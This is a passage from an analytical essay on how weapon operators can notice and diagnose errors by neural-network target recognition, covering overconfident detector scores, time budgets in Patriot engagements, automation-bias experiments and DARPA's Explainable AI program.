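The scores also have to add up to 1, and the list has no entry for "none of these". A score of 0.95 can therefore mean either that the vehicle closely matches the launchers in the training images, or that it matches nothing in them but is more like a launcher than like a bus. The operator sees "launcher 0.95" in both cases. The small drop from 0.98 is no warning, since a genuine launcher half hidden by trees could easily score less. Calibration brings scores into line with how often the labels are right, but only for images like the ones the developers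 calibrated on, which included no cranes.

Real label lists can be just as short. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the 11 entries in a standard collection of military radar images: ten vehicles, including a bulldozer, and a geometric test object. A network with that list and no way to reject unfamiliar objects must label a school bus as one of the 11. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, still lists a warning for unfamiliar targets as future work.

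The crane's score is also plausible. In Lee and colleagues' paper, a detector trained to detect horses but not giraffes labelled a giraffe "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) attribute the worst overconfidence to unknown objects that resemble known ones, so cranes should cause more overconfident errors than haystacks.

### Why no alarm sounds

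Equipment alarms go off when a part leaves its normal range, such as when a camera dies or a data link drops. They don't go off when a network mislabels a crane, because every part is working normally. The network runs the same multiplications in the same time and produces output in the same format as it does for a correct label. The error can be detected only by comparing the label with the actual vehicle.

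A softmax score of 0.95 for "launcher" means that the network scored that class far above "truck" and "bus." An operator who reads it as a 95 percent chance that the vehicle is a launcher makes the same kind of mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island, who took a light that showed only the command to close a valve as evidence that the valve was closed.

In a close experimental counterpart from robotics, *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) simulated tabletop scenes in which a named item, such as a soup can, stood behind other groceries. The main detector, Grounding DINO, is open-vocabulary, meaning that it searches for whatever the user types instead of working from a fixed list. Its average confidence score was 0.40 both with three items in the way, when the target was visible in every scene, and with 12, when it was visible in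 about one scene in eight. In the scenes where the target was hidden, the detector still passed its threshold about nine times in ten, with the box on a similar item nearby. The score was evidence that an item of that kind was in the picture, but the robot needed to know whether the target itself was visible.

Two other detectors in He's tests did somewhat better because their scores tended to fall as the target disappeared, but their boxes also drifted onto the wrong objects. In real video, 99 percent of the frames where the tracked object was mostly hidden still produced a detection, and 94 percent of those detections missed the object. For a weapon operator, the equivalent would be a launcher driving behind a building while the box moves to the next truck.

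Engineers could have fixed the valve light by wiring it to the valve's actual position, but that remedy isn't available for the network because no sensor directly measures what a vehicle is. The network was supposed to identify the vehicle, so a check has to come from a different sensor or from a person.

An error can also leave no mark on the screen. Detectors learn to treat anything outside their trained classes as background, so an unfamiliar object may get no box. Montoya and colleagues found that a detector trained on road scenes drew no boxes in 59 percent of the images in one standard test set of unfamiliar objects. They also found that detectors tend to mislabel an unfamiliar object as a known class if it resembles one, and to miss it otherwise.

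Detectors can also miss familiar objects if they are small. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) gave Grounding DINO the same wording for objects of different sizes, and its average score was 0.18 for small ones and 0.52 for large ones. Finding half of the objects required a threshold of 0.13 for small ones and 0.48 for large ones. A threshold that suits nearby vehicles would therefore hide many distant ones, and the operator would see empty ground. These scores were too low for how often the boxes were right, so neural networks are not always overconfident.

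### How often detectors are confidently wrong

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct figures for the crane problem. They set a cut-off on the softmax score that kept 95 percent of familiar objects, then counted how many detections from images of unfamiliar objects also passed. Across four combinations of training and test images, 72 to 81 percent did. A score that uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, let through 56 to 60 percent. Their proposed method, which uses the earlier layer where the evidence is still strong, let through 14 to 44 percent.

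The first of those ranges is probably too high. Montoya and colleagues found people and dining tables, which the detectors had learned to recognize, in the same standard test images. Some of the supposed errors were therefore correct, though it is hard to say how many. Lee and colleagues also counted only objects that had received a box.

Detectors make far fewer errors when they search for objects that are not there. In a small trial within *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), an open-vocabulary detector looked for everyday objects absent from 100 photographs. It returned a box in 649 of 17,947 searches, or under 4 percent, even with a cut-off as low as 0.10. This fits the pattern of lookalikes causing the errors, since most absent objects resemble nothing in the picture.

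None of these percentages gives the share of boxes on a console that are wrong, because that share depends on what is in the area. Suppose a district contains two launchers and 200 crane trucks, and the detector labels one crane in 20 as a launcher. The screen will show ten false launchers and at most two real ones, and all of them could have high scores. A detector that did well in testing could still be wrong most of the time it labels something a launcher.

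Vision-language models, which take images and answer in text, can state their confidence in words or numbers, but that confidence is not necessarily reliable. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six leading laboratories answered questions from text whose key evidence was hard to find. Under the original scoring, 72 percent of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100. Under a provisional rescoring that accepted more answers, the figure was about 50 percent. The causes may differ for images. *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that most of the confident mistakes smaller models made on image questions came from visual details that the models had misread or that did not exist.

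A model that generates text can also justify a wrong answer in writing. *Front-to-Back* (2026) tested whether models could match a vehicle seen from the front with the same vehicle seen from another side. In one recorded error, a model justified its match by citing identical yellow and gold stripes on both white vans. An operator would find such an explanation more persuasive than a confidence score alone, but it would be no more reliable.

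*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compared a decade of systems that describe images and found that newer ones made fewer recognition errors. One of its examples, however, is a Gemini model that mistook a lamp for a second gun.

### What an operator could notice

Errors on unfamiliar objects are the hardest to notice from the label and score, as the crane example shows. The operator's best chance of catching one is to look at the image, if the console shows it beside the box and the vehicle is close enough to recognize as a crane. An object with no box is harder to catch because nothing on the display marks it, so the operator has to search the scene as if there were no detector.

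Changes in weather, light or sensor are easier to notice, since the operator can see that the image is dark or full of snow, but it is harder to know how they affect the network. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave two small models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible names, and degraded the photographs in six ways. Compression, glare, tilt and loss of detail did little harm, and neither did blur, which a person would expect to hurt accuracy. Severe darkness cut one model's accuracy from 99 to 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while its stated confidence stayed around 0.87. The other model fell from 97 to 42 percent. Ferdous recommends checking the quality of the image before it reaches the model, because no confidence threshold would have caught the drop in accuracy.

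A change of sensor has a similar effect in a task closer to target recognition. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) reports that night-time infrared images were 21.5 percent of a set of vehicle photographs but accounted for 39 percent of the errors in vehicle type and 53 percent of the errors in make. Their error rate was therefore about twice that of the other images for type and four times for make. An operator who knew this could be more sceptical at night, but the label on the screen would look the same as it does by day.

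An operator can't tell from a label whether the network responded to the target or its background. If the training photographs show launchers mostly in forests, the network may learn to respond partly to trees, and it may then label launchers correctly until one is parked in a town. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch organization TNO compared how a general image-and-text model represented dogs and military vehicles. Images of dogs grouped together by breed, while vehicles cropped from three Ukrainian videos grouped largely by which video they came from. The researchers suspect that the monotonous surroundings of military vehicles got mixed into the model's representation of them, though three videos are weak evidence. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in their own safeguard. When they gave it boxes containing no object, it could still partly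 distinguish one set of test images from another, so it was reacting to the scene as well as the object. Developers hope that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, will help operators notice such problems.

Deliberate deception causes the fourth kind of failure. Alblas and colleagues mention camouflage and smoke among the conditions that degrade recognition, and an opponent can also use decoys or alter a vehicle's appearance to mislead the software. Smoke is obvious on the screen, but a good decoy deceives a person as well as a network. Markings meant to fool only the software might look odd to a person, in which case the operator gets more warning from the picture than from the score. An opponent who knows the system will also look for its failures, so a crew cannot assume that errors will be as rare as they were in testing.

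### Does learned perception make diagnosis harder?

Engineers normally go through a rule-based system part by part and ask how each could fail and with what effect. Alblas and colleagues explain that this method does not fully carry over to neural networks, because nobody has written down the boundary between one class and another, and testers cannot try every possible image. Testers have to use a sample of images and look for patterns in the failures. If they find a faulty rule, as Patriot's testers did, they can at least put a warning in the manual. For a network, the manual can usually only list conditions in which the network has performed badly so far.

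Networks and people often get different images wrong. Researchers measure this with error consistency, which is 0 when two observers are right or wrong on the same images no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always succeed and fail together. *LAION-C* (2025) reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and a range of vision models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on distorted pictures and found that no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, although vision-language models came closest. An operator therefore cannot reliably predict the network's mistakes by asking which images would confuse a person.

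Past experience is also a poor guide. Alblas and colleagues ran one model on 289 vehicle images from the three Ukrainian videos, and it was right on 81 percent of the images from one video, 88 percent from another and 45 percent from the third, which had poor image quality. A crew that had worked with the first two kinds of footage would have had good reason to trust the labels, but more than half of the labels on the third would have been wrong. In a separate test on photographs of dogs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 90 to 38 percent after the researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars.

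On the other hand, Patriot and Aegis crews made mistakes with software whose rules engineers had written by hand. A crew with a minute to decide has no time to look up a rule. Even if a developer with months to spare can understand such software better than a neural network, the two may be equally opaque to an operator.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that operators don't need to know why a system acts as it does if they can predict when it will go wrong. Wood compares such systems to military dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a handler who knows the animal can tell when it is likely to misbehave. Wood claims to distinguish six kinds of sniffing in the family dog, and says a stranger could not do so even with a written description. On this view, explanations mostly help the people who design and repair a system, while operators need long practice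 with the particular system they will use.

This is a good account of what operators need, but it is less clear that networks provide it. A handler spends years with one dog, whereas retraining a network can change its mistakes overnight, and moving it to a new region can change them without retraining. Some regularities do seem learnable. Both of Ferdous's models failed in severe darkness, so an operator could learn a rule like "do not trust it in the dark". Practice seems much less likely to teach operators that a certain model of crane scores 0.95, unless they have already encountered that crane.

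The best argument that operators can catch a network's errors is that they can look at the picture themselves. The Patriot crew had only a symbol for the Tornado and could not see the jet, but an operator with a camera image can compare the label with the vehicle. Networks and people fail on different images, which makes a network's errors hard to predict but easier to catch, because a person would often correctly identify a vehicle that the network got wrong.

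In *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues describe target recognition in which software searches large amounts of imagery and highlights possible targets, and analysts decide whether the evidence supports each one. They want explanations to help analysts with this check, but they don't measure how many errors the analysts would catch. Lookalikes are a particular worry because the objects most likely to get a confident wrong label are also the ones whose label a hurried person might accept. The label itself is also a worry, since a box reading "launcher" could sway someone looking at a blurred crane, much as the "F-14" label swayed the crew of the Vincennes.

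Checking by eye suits an analyst who has a clear daylight image, a highlighted object and time to zoom in. That analyst can reject a false detection, such as the crane, without knowing how the network reached its answer. It suits a crew much less when the target is a few pixels wide, when the image comes from a radar and takes training to read, or when the display shows only a track. The operator then depends on the network's score, and a network gives the operator less information than a rule would. Checking by eye also works poorly in a wide-area search, because the objects that the detector missed have no boxes to check.

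A network's opacity does the most harm after the operator notices the first mistake. An operator who recognizes one false launcher still has to decide whether to trust the other boxes on the screen. The cause might be one odd crane, dust on the lens, or a region full of vehicles unlike any in the network's training data, and each calls for a different response. If the system used written rules, an engineer might be able to tell the crew by telephone which labels to distrust, but diagnosing a network would probably require collecting more images and running tests. Meanwhile, the crew would have to choose between ignoring all the labels and continuing to use them.

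## How much diagnosis fits into an engagement

A crew in the middle of an engagement cannot stop to collect more images and run tests on its detector. It has only the time that the target, the weapon and the chain of command leave over. A rough budget shows whether a diagnosis can fit:

time available − machine processing − time to act > time to notice + time to interpret + time to verify

The time available runs from the moment the sensors first pick up the target to the last moment when a decision to fire or hold fire still makes a difference. Machine processing is the work the software must finish before the screen shows a result. Acting includes preparing the weapon as well as pressing the button. The operator's diagnostic work is noticing that something may be wrong, working out what it is (the label, the sensor or the weapon's mode could be at fault) and checking that conclusion against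 other evidence.

### A Patriot example

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a presentation for an MIT course, gives approximate times for the steps of a Patriot engagement. Radar and other sensors take about 20 seconds to detect a launch. The officer in charge of the console, helped by an assistant, then takes 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the expected impact point and the identity of the target. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20 seconds.

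Suppose, for illustration, that the crew has 90 seconds before the interceptor must leave. If detection and launch preparation take 40 seconds, 50 remain. A check that takes 10 or 30 seconds fits, but if it takes a minute, the crew would have to decide before it finished. Bertuccelli gives flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. Ninety seconds is therefore a tight case, though the crew has less than the full flight time because the battery may detect a missile late and the interceptor needs time to reach it.

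The time available to check each track shrinks quickly if one officer has to check several in turn. The table uses the same 40 seconds for the fixed steps, assuming the machine can carry them out for all tracks at once.

| Time available (seconds) | Left for checking one track | Left per track, two tracks | Left per track, five tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 90 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
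| 180 | 140 | 70 | 28 |

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which on these figures leaves 20 seconds, enough for the fastest checks in Bertuccelli's range, such as the IFF query that had seemed to confirm the wrong label.

In a real engagement, some steps can overlap, since a crew can begin checking a track while the radar is still refining it. That gives them more time. But the 10 to 60 seconds seem to cover a routine verification. Working out why something looks odd would take extra time, and Bertuccelli gives no figure for it.

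The mode determines what happens when an operator runs out of time. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves, which is roughly Patriot's semi-automatic mode. At level 6, the computer acts unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time, which is closer to the automatic mode. If the computer suggests firing and the operator is still checking when time runs out, the system holds fire at level 5 but fires at level 6. Designers who choose between these levels are therefore choosing whether an unfinished diagnosis risks letting a real threat through or firing at the wrong target.

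### Engagements without a fixed clock, and weapons without a link

In air defence, the time available for diagnosis depends mostly on the speed of the incoming object, but in other kinds of targeting people set it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reporting on the Maven Smart System, a US military system that uses computer vision and other data to identify targets. In the US war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders for a decision within minutes, a process that had once taken hours or days. Before that, an Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

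A few minutes is plenty to look at one clear image of one vehicle, but it may be too little to ask for a second sensor pass or find out whether the detector has been unreliable all morning. Operators may have to hurry if a mobile launcher could drive away, but buildings are usually less urgent, so much of the pressure comes from how many targets the commander wants to strike that day. Some of the 2,000 people in the older cell were presumably in a position to notice mistakes.

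According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends suspected combatants as targets, decided on strikes in seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the decisive judgment before operators reviewed any targets, and giving operators more time per target would not have changed it.

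Some weapons leave the operator no time for diagnosis in the final phase. An attack drone may fly the last stretch on its own software after jamming cuts its radio link, and some missiles home on a target with no link back to the launcher. If the software then switches to the wrong vehicle, nobody can see the error or stop the attack, whereas a Patriot crew can still abort. The operator has to do all the diagnosis before release, using a picture taken from farther away than the one the network will use at the end.

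### What time pressure does to people with a decision aid

People may skip a check even when they have time for it. Several experiments have varied the time limit for participants working with automated advice.

The study closest to a weapon console used a simulated drone task in which participants looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people depended more on the aid when they were under time pressure. This improved the combined performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. A neural network's accuracy can collapse when the footage changes, so the same network can be reliable one day and unreliable later the same week, and a hurried crew would depend on it more in both cases.

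Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues measured the effect more finely in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023). In their second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles online, choosing a medicine for a sick alien based on its symptoms and a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw a countdown that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, but they could take longer. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that a participant gave as their answer.

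| When the AI's advice appeared | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 |
| After the participant's first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 |

Participants who saw the advice from the start worked almost twice as fast with a timer, and their average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74 out of 1. The drop came almost entirely from puzzles where the AI's advice was wrong or second-best, which are the ones that matter for diagnosis, so a supervisor who looked only at overall results would underestimate the harm. The aid was still worth having, because people who worked without it dropped from 0.66 to 0.51 under the timer.

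Their first experiment, with 159 people, had a less clear result. The same participants alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and overreliance on advice shown at the start did not rise significantly in the timed blocks. The researchers noticed that this was because people who had worked against the clock kept working in much the same way after it was gone. Weapon crews who train mainly on fast drills might carry the habit into situations where they have time to look, though nobody has shown this.

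Rushing also changes how people search. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. Participants had 5 or 10 seconds per bag and used the mouse to uncover one small patch at a time, which let the researchers record how much they inspected. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time announced in advance whether the bag held a threat. The 5-second group detected threats less well, and the aid did not prevent this. When a bag held no threat, this group also uncovered less of it before answering. An operator searching a scene for vehicles that the detector missed has a similar task and can easily cut the search short.

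The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues put down to its moderate reliability. Adding a mediocre detector to a screen may therefore do harm, although trained screeners might have used it better than the novices did.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants in a pathology task moved further towards an AI's advice when pressed for time. Their reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it). People with more clinical experience relied on it less, so expertise seems to help somewhat.

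Better displays may not make up for having less time to decide. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More transparent displays, which gave more information about the automation and its advice, made decisions more accurate but did not cancel the harm from the shorter time limit. People have to read an explanation before they can use it, which leaves less time to decide.

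Time pressure does not always change how people approach a problem. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the time limits towards the end. Participants used the automation more often but did not significantly change their approach.

### The West Point study

All of these participants were civilians, and most had no experience with the task. Kahn and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on people in military training. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

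Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten harder rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with features partly or wholly hidden. After answering, they usually received advice. The researchers attributed it to an AI or a human analyst that had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep their answer or change it.

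In the nine-country sample, people with a moderate background in AI relied on the AI most. They changed their answer after its advice 25 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid features as well as shortening the time limit, so the difference can't be attributed to the shorter time limit alone.

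For the West Point comparison, Kahn and colleagues used everyone in the earlier sample who had attended university and was 25 or younger. They analysed only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the aircraft against the guide in those rounds.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed, with right and wrong advice together | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
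| Same error, model estimate for wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all the trials analysed. About half of those trials had correct advice, so the error rates when the advice was wrong are roughly twice as high. The model estimates correct for this, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

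The bottom row is much weaker evidence. If only about half of the trials gave correct advice, then 45 percent of all trials means that people "rejected" correct advice about nine times out of ten, which is far too often to be distrust. The researchers seem to have counted everyone who did not switch, including those whose first answer already agreed with the advice. They concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. Their conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups may therefore be an artefact of the counting.

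Kahn and colleagues also cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as civilian. This overstates the information Aegis had, since the airliner's IFF code did not mark it as civilian.

Another difficulty is that Horowitz and Kahn describe the 10 or 7 seconds as time "to make an identification", and neither they nor Kahn and colleagues specify whether the limit also covered the second stage, when people saw the advice and could revise their answers. This probably matters. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and others which found that cutting the time for revising an answer usually made people rely on an AI less, presumably because keeping the first answer is quicker. If the limit did cover revision, it may have held the error rates down. If it did not, the experiment tested whether people keep a hurried first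 answer once they are no longer under time pressure.

Either way, participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. In the alien puzzles, this order was associated with less overreliance under time pressure. Operators normally see a detector's label and the image together, so the West Point rates could be too optimistic for them.

It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training. The cadets scored 77 percent in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52 percent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the statistical model controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a coarse measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited) and knew more about AI than the public sample did. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets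 in May 2025, and AI tools spread widely in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognizing an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, which is true of the first answer but less obviously true of the decision to trust an AI's correction.

Cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Both advisers were wrong equally often in this experiment, so the cadets were responding to the description. Instructors would want cadets to pay attention to testing, but an overconfident briefing about a new detector would presumably sway them in the same way.

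The West Point study did not test missed alarms. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so the researchers could not measure whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert. The study therefore gives no error rate for cases where a detector draws no box around a real launcher.

### When there is nothing to check against

Participants in another study deferred much more often, and they had no time limit for deliberating. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission. They saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then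 answered again and decided whether to fire.

When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those trials fell from about 72 percent to 54 percent.

The West Point percentages have a different base because they include trials where the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, the cadets gave way in roughly 11 percent of their disagreements with wrong advice and the public in roughly 35 percent, both well below 58 percent.

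The most likely reason for the gap is that participants in the drone task could no longer see the symbol and were unsure of their memory. In the easier aircraft rounds, the wings and tail were partly visible and people had a guide to compare them with. Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to produce uncertainty and say that it does not model real targeting, and a friendly talking robot may have added some pressure. Still, having unlimited time did not protect the participants. An operator who sees only a symbol on a map is in a similar position, and a longer veto period alone would do little good.

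### Blaming the right machine

The simplest diagnosis is deciding whether to accept one label. A modern console may combine a detector, a tracker and software that recommends a weapon, so an operator who notices a problem has to work out which of them to distrust.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a version of this problem with 26 video-game players. Each player commanded a naval force with five aircraft and had two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and the other how many should attack the enemy's. Every minute, players had 30 seconds to make a decision while the game kept running, and a game lasted up to seven minutes. They could watch the score change, but they learned the final result only after a series of decisions.

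Neither adviser was fully reliable. The defensive one tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, although players did better when they launched defenders late and a few at a time. The timing of the attack mattered much less. Yet after a bad game, many players kept their defensive strategy and switched from early to late attack launches. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong part of the system. They suggest that players who lost felt they had too little defence, so they held aircraft back, which seemed cautious but didn't correct their defensive strategy.

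Parakh and Feigh inferred which adviser the players blamed only indirectly, from what the players changed next. They also asked the players when they thought each adviser had been wrong, but have not yet analysed the answers. A player might have known that the defensive advice was poor but found the attack easier to adjust. The "right" strategy was the one that scored best in these games, and players who departed from the advice received different advice afterwards. The experiment did not include a version with immediate feedback or a single adviser, so it cannot show that the delay or the number of AIs caused the mistake.

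Even so, these players had advantages that a weapon crew may lack. They saw a score after every game and played six in a row, whereas a crew may never learn what the vehicle it destroyed really was.

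## What DARPA's Explainable AI program built and measured

Parakh and Feigh's players might have blamed the right adviser if each adviser could have explained its recommendations. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, pursued that idea from 2017 to 2021 through its explainable AI (XAI) program, which included twelve research teams. XAI methods are meant to let people understand why a model gave an output and when it will fail.

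### The promise to users

DARPA called for proposals in August 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the program's manager, Gunning (2016), told applicants that machine-learning software could not answer its users' questions about why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. Gunning promised that users of an explainable system would be able to say "I know when you fail" and "I know why you erred". A weapon operator who knew both while using the system would have most of a real-time diagnosis.

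Gunning aimed the program at end users more than at engineers and chose two areas for testing. In data analytics, software searches large amounts of images, video and text for items of interest, such as two trucks at a loading point. An intelligence analyst then decides which items to report and which are false alarms. In autonomy, an operator sends a simulated drone on a series of missions.

The analyst would see the explanation before deciding. The drone operator would see it later, in an after-action review, and use it to choose which future tasks to give the drone. Neither area required anybody to catch an error during a mission. DARPA had promised more than it planned to test, since Gunning's evaluation plan put identifying and correcting errors under the heading "Extra Credit".

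### Eleven technical teams and three routes

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that eight worked on data analytics and six on autonomy, including three that did both. Gunning had expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year, or roughly $35 million to $88 million for eleven teams over four years. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the work.

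In the laboratory's design, users performed a task with four versions of a system: one that explained every output, one that explained only some things, one that gave no explanations, and a standard system that could not produce explanations. Because the first and third versions use the same underlying model, comparing them isolates the effect of the explanations.

Gunning assumed that the most accurate kinds of model would be the hardest to explain. He illustrated this trade-off with a chart that plotted no measurements. It put deep neural networks at the accurate but hard-to-explain end and decision trees at the other. DARPA funded three approaches to overcoming the trade-off.

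Some teams built interpretable models, which a person can read directly. A decision tree, for example, reaches its label through a series of yes-or-no questions. The team led by the University of Texas at Dallas combined logic with probability in models that recognized activities in cooking videos, and its interface let users correct the model.

Other teams kept the neural network and changed or extended it so that it also produced reasons, an approach DARPA called deep explanation. The team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies matched individual units inside a network with things people have words for, so its system could justify the label "bicycle" by pointing to two wheels and handlebars.

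The remaining approach, model induction, treats the network as a black box. Software varies the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simpler model that behaves like the network. The user reads the simpler model. The team at Charles River Analytics searched inside the network for concepts that users would recognize, then removed or restored each concept to measure its effect on the output. The team's *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) explains that such indirect methods are necessary because nobody can directly read how a reasonably complex agent gets from its observations to its actions.

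If the system justified scoring the invented crane truck 0.95 as a launcher by pointing to a long launch tube on a heavy chassis, the operator could look for the tube, see a boom, and reject the label. If it mentioned only the heavy chassis, the explanation could be faithful to the network and still not help the operator catch the error, since real launchers have heavy chassis too. An explanation that comes from a simpler model fitted to the network has another risk. The simpler model imitates the network on the inputs the software tried, but it may behave differently on an odd vehicle, which is where the operator needs it most.

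### Plans that did not survive

Gunning wanted the teams to finish on common test problems and told applicants to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project". The program's managers and its chief evaluator write in a retrospective in *Applied AI Letters* (2021) that it soon seemed more valuable to explore many approaches in many domains. The teams' subjects included Atari games, self-driving cars, medical images, questions about photographs and a simulated supply drone. Without common test problems, the Naval Research Laboratory scored the design of each team's user study, including the task, users, hypothesis and analysis.

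That probably produced better experiments, but it left no common measure for comparing them. The results can't show whether users did better with interpretable models than with explanations from inside a network, because the teams never tested both on the same task with the same kind of people.

The psychology team was supposed to write a computational model that would predict how good an explanation was and how much it would help, then check the predictions against the other teams' results. The retrospective calls this goal "a bridge too far". The team instead produced a descriptive model, in which an explanation changes the user's mental model (their picture of how the system works), which in turn affects how well the user performs and how much they trust the system. The descriptive model helps researchers decide what to measure, but console designers can't use it to calculate whether an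 explanation will help a crew, so they have to test the explanation on people.

The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explanation also looked weaker by the end of the program. Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning as program manager in 2019, gives an example from the team at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from July 2021. The team's software, Guided Zoom, finds the evidence in the image that led to the network's first answer and compares it with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the two don't match, the software can change the answer. On a test of telling similar aircraft apart, accuracy rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent, which removes about one error in nine. The software uses this explanation to check the network's answer, and the operator never sees it.

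### What 12,700 people showed

Researchers guided about 1,900 of the participants through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks. Turek drew several conclusions from these studies:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them.
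- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could lower performance.

The preference is poor evidence that users can diagnose failures. People can like an explanation and still accept a wrong label, and a more likeable system may be harder to doubt. Turek's finding that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could also give it advice is poor evidence too. Patriot crews' high trust in their system was part of the problem.

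Turek's third conclusion is much more encouraging for operators, since a confident error on an unfamiliar vehicle is a case where the AI is wrong and the input is unusual. But the fourth conclusion applies at the same moment, because an operator in the last minute of an engagement has very little attention to spare. Turek gives no effect sizes for any of these conclusions, so the size of the benefits and drawbacks of explanations has to come from individual studies.

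### Two explanations of a game-playing agent

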